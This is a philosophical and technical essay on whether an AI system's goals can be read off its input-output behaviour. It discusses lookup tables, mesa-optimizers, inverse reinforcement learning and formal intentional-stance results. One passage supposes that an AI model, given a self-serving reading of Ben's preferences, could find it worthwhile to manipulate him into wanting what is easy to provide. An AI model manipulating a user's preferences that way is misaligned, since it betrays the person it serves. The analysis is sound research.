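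Putnam compares pain to polio. Doctors used "polio" to mean the disease that normally causes certain symptoms, so they could later discover that some patients with all the symptoms didn't have it. Pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing, and a cause can occur without its usual effects. A behaviorist may object that nobody could test whether the silent Spartans are in pain, but Putnam replies that scientists could examine their brains. If researchers learned to decode people's unspoken thoughts from some kind of brain wave, and the same method turned the Spartans' waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance would be a poor explanation for the result.

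*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviorism by weakening what it requires. People in pain need not moan, as long as being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how they are disposed to behave. Putnam's own story includes such a difference for the milder Spartans. He imagines persuading one of them to adopt our customs, after which the convert groans as we do and reports that his earlier pains were just as intense. Since persuasion is an input, a Spartan in pain and one who feels nothing have different input-output functions. For a counterexample to the invariance test, Putnam needs Spartans whom no argument, drug or bribe would lead to respond differently. Such people seem conceivable, but they are much stranger than people with remarkable self-control.

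### From intelligence to wanting

Block regards the older objections to behaviorist accounts of desire, including Chisholm and Geach's, as decisive. But their objection rules out only behavioral definitions of single desires. The lookup table tests whether a system's desires, taken together, depend only on its behavior.

Suppose a language model spends a long conversation trying to talk a user out of quitting a job, and it really wants the user to stay. The table copied from the model gives the same replies with the same probabilities. If the table wants nothing, then goals are not behavioral properties, but the premise that the table wants nothing needs defending.

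Block denies that his machine is intelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary kind. That is a good reason to deny that something thinks or reasons, but a weaker reason to deny that it wants anything, since a frog presumably wants flies without doing much reasoning. A better reason is that one desire can explain many actions. Anna's desire for ice cream causes several different actions, and if she lost it, all of them would stop. In the table, every reply has its own row, so someone could change one without changing the rest, and no single entry controls all the replies that seem aimed at keeping the user in the job. If a desire is a common cause of many actions, the table has no desires.

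This argument will mostly persuade people who already think of desires as causes. For Dennett, desires are patterns in behavior, and the table's replies have the same pattern as the model's. Block could expect most readers to agree that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. An internalist can't assume the same agreement about goals, because disagreement about thermostats suggests that people apply "wants" more freely than "thinks". Applied to goals, Block's argument clarifies what internalists believe, but it doesn't refute an interpretationist who is willing to say that the table has goals.

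### Replies to Block

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's diagnosis. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, so the example supports a version of behaviorism. In an earlier paper, *A note on the Chinese room*, he found a behavioral failure in John Searle's imagined room, where a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. The man couldn't correctly answer "What is the time?"

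Block's machine couldn't answer that either, and its list would contain nothing about this week's news. Block replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. More generally, if the table fails on a question that the original system would answer, the two have different input-output functions and were never a counterexample to the invariance test. If the original system uses a clock, we can count the clock reading as part of the input and give the table a row for every combination of conversation and reading. Once the functions match, no difference in behavior can disqualify the table.

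The time limit raises a similar problem, because the machine runs out of replies after an hour and a person doesn't. Block points out that people die, so they couldn't pass a test of unlimited length either. Posting online as NedBlock (2010), he concluded that passing a Turing test of finite length doesn't entail intelligence. A table copied from a language model with a maximum prompt length avoids the problem, since the model has the same limit.

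Some would reply that the goals behind the table are real but belong to whoever filled it in. Block credits his machine's intelligence to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. McDermott imagines an army of actors who write Aunt Bertha's replies. If they write each reply just before the judge needs it, the judge is plainly talking to the actors. McDermott sees no point at which a longer delay between writing and delivery would change that, so he treats any table that actors filled in as a conduit for their minds.

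This reply doesn't support the claim that goals reduce to behavior, because if the apparent goals belong to the actors, the table has none of its own, even though it behaves like a system that does. The table also doesn't need authors. Block notes that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

McDermott's main objection is more troubling for Block. Suppose someone has written a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance and storing them. A program that runs for only an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could in principle compute every result in advance and turn the program into a table. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. He concludes that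 nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

However, optimization doesn't always preserve what a program is doing. A programmer could replace a chess program's search with stored moves, one position at a time. No single replacement seems to stop it from being a program that searches, but by the end it doesn't search at all. A series of changes that each look harmless can therefore remove a property of the mechanism. Whether they also remove a goal depends on whether having a goal is such a property, which the two sides dispute.

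Another objection is that the table would be too large for such a machine to exist. Block answers that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a counterexample to that claim only has to be logically possible. But people who worry about AI may care more about machines that someone could build than about the concept. They might accept the narrower claim that any two systems of feasible size with the same input-output function have the same goals.

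Block discusses a similar restriction on intelligence, which he says Dennett favored. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that anyone who accepts this definition already concedes his point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. His reply seems right. The restriction also fits awkwardly with Dennett's view that Ruth and Sally want the same things despite their different internal workings, unless intelligence and desire follow different rules.

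Small lookup tables are easy to build. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each with an X, an O or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. One program could store a good move for each board. Another could examine every possible continuation and choose the move with the best result for its side. If they break ties in the same way, they will play identically.

### Objectives inside a system

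*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. By this definition, only the tic-tac-toe program that looks ahead would be an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the optimizing. According to the paper, being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure and not on its input-output behavior, and a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be one. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Evan Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative.

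Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of objective. A system's behavioral objective is the one it appears to optimize. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring rewards from behavior, would recover. Arguably even a brick has a behavioral objective, since a reward of 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else will always fit. A mesa-objective, by contrast, is the objective that a trained network actually uses in its own search. ("Mesa" comes from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". The training process is an optimizer, and the network is another one beneath it.)

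This gives internalists a positive requirement for having a goal, whereas Block only identified a mechanism that isn't enough for intelligence. But search is a demanding requirement, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that concern them. The CoinRun agent, for example, competently ran to the right in unfamiliar levels. If its network turned out to have reflexes but no search, many people would probably still say that its goal was to go right.

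Internalists also have to avoid treating every internal difference as a difference in goals. In a network with two hidden units, for example, the top unit might give x when the input x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the bottom unit gives −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 2 times the top value plus 5 times the bottom value. Swapping the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the hidden values for an input of 4 from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4, but the output is still 8. The output also stays the same for every other input. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings, all of which compute the same function.

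Reordering a chatbot's units surely wouldn't change its goals, but it could if a goal were identified with activity in the 17th unit. Internalists should instead identify a goal by the role an internal state plays, including what produces the state, what it affects and how it guides the output. Reordering the units preserves that role and therefore the goal.

Other changes are harder to judge. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts a maze-solver that uses depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up, with one that relies on good heuristics. Even if both take the same route through every maze, only the first is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. A more permissive internalist might say that both have the goal of reaching the exit, because both represent it in some way and use that representation to choose turns.

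### Whether limited size forces structure

A lookup table for an hour of conversation is impossible to build, so any real system that converses well must produce its replies using less storage than the table would need. For example, a network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of storage, too few to hold a separate entry for each of 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts. This rules out a full table but doesn't show how the network produces its replies.

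Sometimes size and behavior together reveal the mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses the example of finite automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move among a fixed set of states. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol can lead to several, and the machine accepts a string if any of the resulting paths ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, so input-output behavior alone can't show which type a machine is. But the equivalent may be far larger. To test whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string of 0s and 1s is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states, while a deterministic one needs 1,024. An automaton that does this with 11 states must therefore be nondeterministic.

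Hubinger and colleagues think that a training process that favors short programs could similarly favor search. Listing every turn in a long, complicated maze takes a long program, while a general method for solving mazes can be short, so training might produce a network that searches even if it trains on only one maze. But search takes time, so penalizing slow computation favors stored rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues also speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be an optimizer in their sense. If that is true, a strict enough limit on circuit size would rule out search.

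Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. This seems at first to offer a firmer link between behavior and structure. People use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but in the theorem it means an estimate of the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state.

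The agent in the theorem receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, and it can get from any state to any other.

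The proof gives the agent revealing choices. For example, a robot is in a hall with a kitchen door that sticks, so each attempt to go through succeeds 70% of the time. The robot can aim to get through either at most r times in ten attempts or more than r times. The goal specifies a different first move for each option, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.

When r is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so an optimal robot chooses "more than six". When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it chooses "at most seven". An observer can calculate from this switch that an attempt succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. The observer needs only the robot's opening moves, so the robot doesn't have to attempt the door during the questioning.

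Deeper goals allow better estimates. If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues proved that its policy places no useful limits on the probabilities.

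In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the probabilities were recovered with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can observe only partly, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half.

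The observer in this procedure uses only the agent's policy, so any two agents with the same policy yield the same world model. Containing a world model in this sense is therefore a behavioral property, and a lookup table can have it. If a table stored the robot's opening move for every goal, the same questions would extract the same estimate for the door. Richens and colleagues note that they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

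The theorem does have one consequence for mechanism. An agent's internal workings determine its policy, so they must contain the information about the environment. That information could be in a compact model that the agent consults before every move or scattered across the rows of an enormous table.

An observer can't use the theorem to identify the agent's own goals either, because the observer supplies every goal in the questions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a known environment, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the environment from a policy and known goals.

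## How many goals fit a fully known policy

An observer could know a system's whole policy and still not know its goals. Without assumptions about how rational the system is, every goal remains possible. Even if the observer assumes perfect rationality, many goals remain possible because the observer doesn't know what the system believes.

### Any goal fits, given the right planner

Ben smokes every evening but never in the morning. His policy covers two states, morning and evening, and two actions, smoking and refraining. Most people would guess that he wants to quit but runs out of willpower by evening. That guess can be written as a compatible pair, with a reward of 1 for refraining at any time and a planner that picks the highest-reward action in the morning and the lowest-reward action in the evening.

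Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any reward function R is compatible with any policy π. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Since p returns π when given R, the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. The policy alone therefore gives an observer no information about R.

If each of Ben's four combinations of state and action has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. There are four policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners. For any given reward function, a quarter of the planners, about 1.07 billion, return Ben's policy. An observer who starts out treating all planners as equally likely, whatever Ben wants, therefore learns nothing from Ben's policy about what he wants.

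Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. Their reward functions appear below beside the one for wanting to quit.

| State | Action | Ben does this | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π | Wants to quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | Refrain | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Morning | Smoke | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening | Refrain | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
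| Evening | Smoke | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The indifferent planner, which returns Ben's policy for every reward function, is paired with the reward function that is zero everywhere. On this reading Ben wants nothing. The greedy planner is paired with R_π, which gives 1 for whatever Ben does and 0 for anything else, so he wants to smoke only in the evening and always does what he wants. The anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, is paired with −R_π, so Ben always does what he likes least. In the morning he refrains, at −1, instead of smoking, at 0, and in the evening he smokes, at −1, instead of refraining, at 0.

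A degenerate pair can be sensible. For the robot that heads for the kitchen and stays there, R_π is exactly the reward function for being in the kitchen. But the same construction works for any policy, however aimless.

Someone who wants to help Ben might hope to hedge, by acting in a way that turns out reasonably well whatever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little this can achieve. The regret of a policy π for a reward function R is the total reward that the best policy for R would expect to collect, minus what π would expect to collect. For every policy π,

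max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

So whatever the helper does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible for some reward function. Suppose the helper makes a single choice between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1. The maximum regret is 2, from getting −1 when 1 was available. A helper who always picks the same action risks this maximum. The best hedge is to toss a coin. If one action is worth 1 and the other −1, the coin toss gets 0 on average, so the regret is 1, half the maximum.

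### Why short descriptions don't help

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer simpler ones, but this preference doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. By this measure, the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

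A small addition to the shortest program that describes a compatible pair (p, R) makes it print the policy π, since applying p to R gives π. Another small addition turns a program for π into one for a degenerate pair, such as "give 1 for doing what π does, and pick the highest reward". If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the two additions together take 200, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

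The argument needs a condition on the programming language, because a perverse language could make the additions enormous. A language is c-reasonable if none of four conversions lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c. Three of the conversions turn a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs for the same policy, and the fourth reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are all within c of the shortest compatible pair in description length (Proposition 7). They also prove that the pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) are within c of each other, where −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative (Proposition 8). Under Ben's negated pair, he wants to smoke all day but fails to act on that desire in the morning.

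They acknowledge that the result fails in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character description "0" and every other pair takes pages to describe. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem, although it would be odd if what Ben wants depended on the answer.

A simplicity prior could still strongly favor one of these pairs, even though they are within c of each other. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. But a difference that small might easily reflect the language, such as whether it has a shorter command for "highest" than for "lowest", and that's a poor reason to conclude that Ben wants to quit.

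Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is also much longer than the degenerate ones, in which case a simplicity prior would count heavily against the truth. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to quantify that person's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an account of such a person has to include the strength of the effect for each product. It also includes judgments that the policy doesn't supply. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational when someone argues with them. The conjecture remains unproven partly because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely, and a good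 definition would already solve much of the problem.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to exclude degenerate pairs. Penalizing slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could get around this by dividing the states in two and using a different degenerate pair for each part.

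### When experiments can identify a goal

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually worry about a milder ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent behaves optimally in an environment it understands. Even then, its behavior in one environment may not be enough to identify its goals. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x of a maze may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller one at square y. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In the paper's example, the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows that y also has a reward and gives some idea of its size.

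An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can recover the reward of every state, apart from the choice of units. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst.
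2. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay put or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is close to indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

One environment can test many states at once. With 16 states, it takes four rounds to find the best state, four more to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles to narrow every remaining reward to a range of less than 0.01. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Amin and Singh must exclude an agent that gives every state the same reward, because all behavior is optimal for such an agent and it could behave exactly like an agent with some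 other goal.

These experiments can't settle what Ben wants, because his full policy already includes what he would do in every environment. We can treat each pair of an environment and a state as one state of a single huge environment, and the indifferent planner still fits his policy. Amin and Singh's procedure succeeds because it assumes the agent acts optimally, which fixes the planner before the first experiment.

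People aren't optimal, so it matters how wrong the assumed planner can be before the inferred goals become wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022) study this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's real planner g turns its reward function R into a policy. A learner who believes the planner is f looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). Two reward functions could count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the learner would infer a reward function equivalent to R if f were the real planner. Skalse and Abate proved that the learner who mistakenly assumes f will still do so exactly when applying g is the same as replacing R with an equivalent reward function and then applying f.

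For example, an agent chooses between two options with rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner assumes that it picks each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the agent is twice as sensitive to reward as the learner assumes, it picks the better option 88% of the time. The learner then infers a gap of 2 between the rewards instead of 1, which is harmless because the ranking is right. If the agent responds to the negative of each reward, it picks the better option only 27% of the time, and the learner concludes that the agent prefers the worse one. The learner's model fits both agents' behavior perfectly, so more data from the same choice would not reveal either error.

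### Whether normative assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some premises, called normative assumptions, that they did not learn from observing behavior. One such assumption might be that someone who fails at a task within their abilities didn't necessarily want to fail.

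Strong enough assumptions can pick out a goal, as optimality does in Amin and Singh's procedure, but it is harder to say which assumptions are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the choice matters a great deal. Ben's full policy includes what he does after seeing a manipulative advertisement or being drugged. On one reading compatible with this policy, Ben is always rational, and his reward function favors the advertised product once he has seen the advertisement. On another, his reward function stays the same, and the advertisement makes him act against it. An AI assistant that gives even a small probability to the first reading may find it worthwhile to manipulate Ben into wanting something that is easy to provide.

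They describe their result as an instance of Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits the question of what an assistant ought to do for Ben better than the question of what Ben wants, which looks like an ordinary question of fact, even if knowing his policy isn't enough to answer it.

The theorem also leaves open whether goals reduce to behavior. Suppose one rule for choosing among compatible pairs were correct for every system and used only the policy. Two systems with the same policy would then always have the same goal, so goals would pass the invariance test, even though nobody could have discovered the rule by watching the systems. Dennett's method has roughly this form, since it starts by assuming rationality and relaxes the assumption when predictions fail. The theorem refutes the idea that a policy determines a goal without any such rule.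 Showing that goals don't reduce to behavior would require two systems with the same policy that call for different normative assumptions.

### What the agent would do with another goal

Compatible pairs of planner and reward function make different predictions about how the agent would behave if its reward function changed. Suppose Ben came to care only about not smoking, at any hour. With the greedy planner, he would give up smoking. With the anti-greedy planner, he would smoke morning and evening, and with the indifferent planner he would carry on as before. His policy can't tell us which he would do, because it covers responses to inputs, and a new reward function is not an input.

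(Sometimes a goal does arrive as an input. If a user tells a chatbot to lose at chess, the chatbot's policy includes what it does next. But the same question then comes up about whatever makes it follow instructions.)

This suggests that choosing between compatible pairs means making a claim about mechanism, and in some cases it does. Two robots could have the same policy but different programs. The first robot's program stores a number for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest number. The second's stores only the action to take in each state. An engineer could overwrite the numbers in the first robot and see its behavior change as the greedy planner predicts. The second has no numbers to overwrite, so the indifferent planner describes it better. An internalist could reasonably say that only the first robot has a goal.

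Looking inside doesn't settle every choice, however. A third robot with the same policy stores the negatives of those numbers and picks the action with the lowest. Its program matches the anti-greedy planner, but an engineer would probably call the numbers costs that the robot minimizes, not rewards that it avoids. The mechanism determines which numbers the program stores and how it uses them, but not whether to call them rewards or costs. If the goal is whatever the selection process promotes, then the robots that maximize rewards and minimize costs have the same goal, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs are two ways to describe it.

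Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case in which the mechanism seems more revealing. Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call with a full house that only four tens can beat. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who saw the code would say that Alice wants the money if she runs the first algorithm and wants to flatter Bob if she runs the second.

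The two algorithms in the example have different input-output functions. If Bob looked nervous, the second Alice would fold and the first would still call. The example therefore doesn't refute the reduction of goals to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in practice one could tell what Alice wants by watching her in other situations. They also point out that reading the code helps only if variables with names like "Bob's behavior" stand for what their names suggest. Symbols in a brain or a neural network are much harder to find because they don't come with names.

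### Love of cheese and fear of cheese

Suppose now that the system is perfectly rational, so the planner is fixed. A mouse at a fork in a maze goes left. It may want cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left, or it may dislike cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right. This is the Chisholm-Geach objection again, and knowing the full policy doesn't answer it.

Suppose a light comes on over one arm of the maze, and the mouse always heads for the light. It may want cheese and believe that the cheese is under the light nine times in ten, or it may want to avoid cheese and believe that the cheese is in the dark arm nine times in ten. Either way, it expects to succeed 90% of the time, so both readings make it perfectly rational. Suppose it then finds cheese under the light on ten runs in a row and still heads for the light. This seems to count against the reading on which it dislikes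 cheese, but only if the mouse learns from experience, since a mouse that was certain of the odds would attribute the ten runs to bad luck.

Dennett's rules would exclude this reading, because they require the observer to assume that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. That assumption is sensible for mice, but it is another normative assumption, this one about belief.

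Even when a system's goal is known, uncertainty about its beliefs can prevent an observer from predicting its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and maximizes patients' health according to its own causal model of the world. It has learned exactly what each treatment does to the patients in its training environment. Its developers consider using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper gives two causal models that agree on all the training data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who saw only the training environment couldn't tell which treatment the system would choose for these patients.

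The training data provably narrow the possibilities a little. The system must believe that treatment 1's success rate among the new patients is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than treatment 0's. If the system is maximizing a proxy that indicates health at least 90% of the time that the real measure does, the range widens to between 64 points lower and 82 points higher. If the relation between the proxy and the real measure is unknown, the data rule out nothing.

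The full policy would include the system's choices for the new patients, so an observer who had it would know what the system would do. The observer could also infer something about the causal model from the policy if they already knew the system's goals.

### Every policy is optimal for something

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study the case where the observer knows a system's whole policy but neither its goal nor its beliefs. They give the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They describe the system as a transducer, which is in effect an input-output function that runs one step at a time. At each step it produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input, and the two together determine how it will behave from then on.

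A second transducer, called a teleo-environment, describes a goal and a set of beliefs. It takes the system's actions as inputs and returns what the system senses, along with a signal of success or no success. The system never receives the success signal. Its supposed goal is to make success happen at least once, and its policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher chance of this. When a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, an observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that kind of success. This test doesn't depend on the real environment, so the supposed beliefs may be wildly false.

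Both readings of the mouse fit this scheme. In one teleo-environment, success is tasting cheese, and the mouse usually tastes cheese when it heads for the light. In the other, success is tasting nothing, and the mouse usually tastes nothing when it heads for the light. Heading for the light is equally likely to succeed in both.

Every system has at least one reading of this kind. In what McGregor and colleagues call the doom environment, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. A system that believed it was in this environment could rationally do anything. This reading is trivial, much like the reward function that is zero everywhere.

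A stricter condition is that the policy be uniquely optimal, so that someone who knew the teleo-environment could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy can meet this condition if and only if it is deterministic.

A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of other policies. If the mouse tosses a coin at the fork, its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have if it always went left or always went right. At least one of those chances must be as high as the average, so always going that way does at least as well as tossing the coin.

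For any deterministic policy, a teleo-environment can be constructed that tests whether a system follows it. As long as the system acts as the policy prescribes, the environment shows it a random input at each step and gives a success signal with probability ¾. After the first deviation, it becomes the doom environment, where success is impossible. A system that never deviates has a (¼)ⁿ chance of no success in n steps, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy might deviate before its first success, and so might fail. Suppose there are two possible inputs and a rival policy differs only in its third action, after one particular sequence of two inputs. That sequence occurs with probability ¼, and the chance of no success in the first three steps is 1/64, so the rival fails with probability 1/256. The success signal has to be uncertain because if success were guaranteed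 by some step, the system could do anything afterwards without reducing its chances.

This result concerns which policies some description singles out. Many descriptions can single out the same policy, just as "the first president of the United States" and "the commander of the Continental Army" both pick out George Washington, so the result does not show that deterministic systems have only one goal. Any deterministic system can be described as believing that it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would often be a useful explanation of a real agent.

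The result undermines the hope of recognizing agents by some special feature of their behavior. A rock that always does nothing has a deterministic policy, so it is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. The classical theorems of decision theory avoid this difficulty because they recover a person's utilities, up to a change of units, from the person's preferences rather than from behavior.

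Requiring the supposed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude any of these readings. McGregor and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after any possible exchange is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, except that it also assumes success hasn't happened yet. Suppose a system can't tell whether it has already succeeded. If it has, action A would bring a second success, and if it hasn't, it needs action B. It should choose B even if it has probably succeeded already, because A could only add a success it doesn't need.

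Limits on a system's abilities complicate the question of which goals fit its policy, because they can change which policy is best for a given goal. In one version of a puzzle from game theory, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who continues past each exit with probability q succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest, at 25%, when q is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver without a memory, although a driver with a memory could succeed every time.

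Two drivers who both toss a coin at every exit have the same policy, even if one has no memory and the other has a good memory that they never use. If the goal is to reach the second exit, this policy is the best one available to the driver without memory, but the other driver could do better by using theirs. If a claim about a system's goals depends on what the system was capable of, it depends on more than the input-output function. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits on capability may help to explain why some interpretations of a system's goals are better than others, which their framework can't yet do. That is a serious gap for an interpretationist, because Dennett counts a system as having goals only when ascribing them is especially useful. It is also why some researchers have tried to measure how well a goal explains behavior.

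### Reading a machine's internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take the opposite approach and interpret a machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a control problem in which an agent's rewards depend on a hidden state of the world that it observes only indirectly. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map that assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. In every internal state, the machine's output must be the optimal action for the assigned belief.

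Their example comes from a control problem that the engineer Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0.5, so the machine takes action 2. In the POMDP, the next hidden state then has probability 0.45 of being 1. The machine receives signal 1, which has probability 0.9 if the hidden state is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.405/0.625 = 0.648. The machine's own update formula, which has no terms for hidden states or probabilities, also moves m to 0.648.

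Under these conditions, two machines with the same input-output function can have different interpretations. For example, suppose two machines receive a barometer reading every morning and always recommend taking an umbrella. The first keeps a number that changes with each reading exactly as the probability of rain should. The second has a single internal state that never changes. If taking the umbrella is the best action whatever the weather, the first machine can be interpreted as an agent that tracks the chance of rain and wants to keep people dry. The second can't be interpreted this way, because its single state would have to stand for a different probability after each reading. So the property of having a particular interpretation of this kind fails the invariance test.

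A machine's internal states don't necessarily fix a single goal. Any machine whose current state and input determine its next state can be described as an agent whose only goal is to produce the outputs it already produces. In this description, the hidden state of the supposed world is an exact copy of the machine's own state, the inputs are random, and the reward is 1 whenever the machine gives the output that goes with that state. Each internal state represents certainty that the hidden state matches it. The beliefs then satisfy Bayes' rule, and every output is optimal.

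## Scoring a mouse's goal-directedness from its behavior

Many goals fit any policy, but some explain it better than others. An observer who assumes that a mouse wants the cheese can predict its moves in many mazes, but assuming that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes doesn't help the observer predict anything new. Researchers have developed scores that measure this difference from behavior, though calculating each score also requires assumptions that don't come from the behavior.

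### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which follows a rule for responding to its inputs. Like Dennett's stances, "agent" and "device" are two ways of describing a system, and both may fit to some extent.

The calculation starts with a set of possible devices. Each device d gets a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. If P(y | x, d) is the probability that device d would produce the observed outputs y from the inputs x, the devices as a group give those outputs the probability

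M_d = Σ w_d P(y | x, d).

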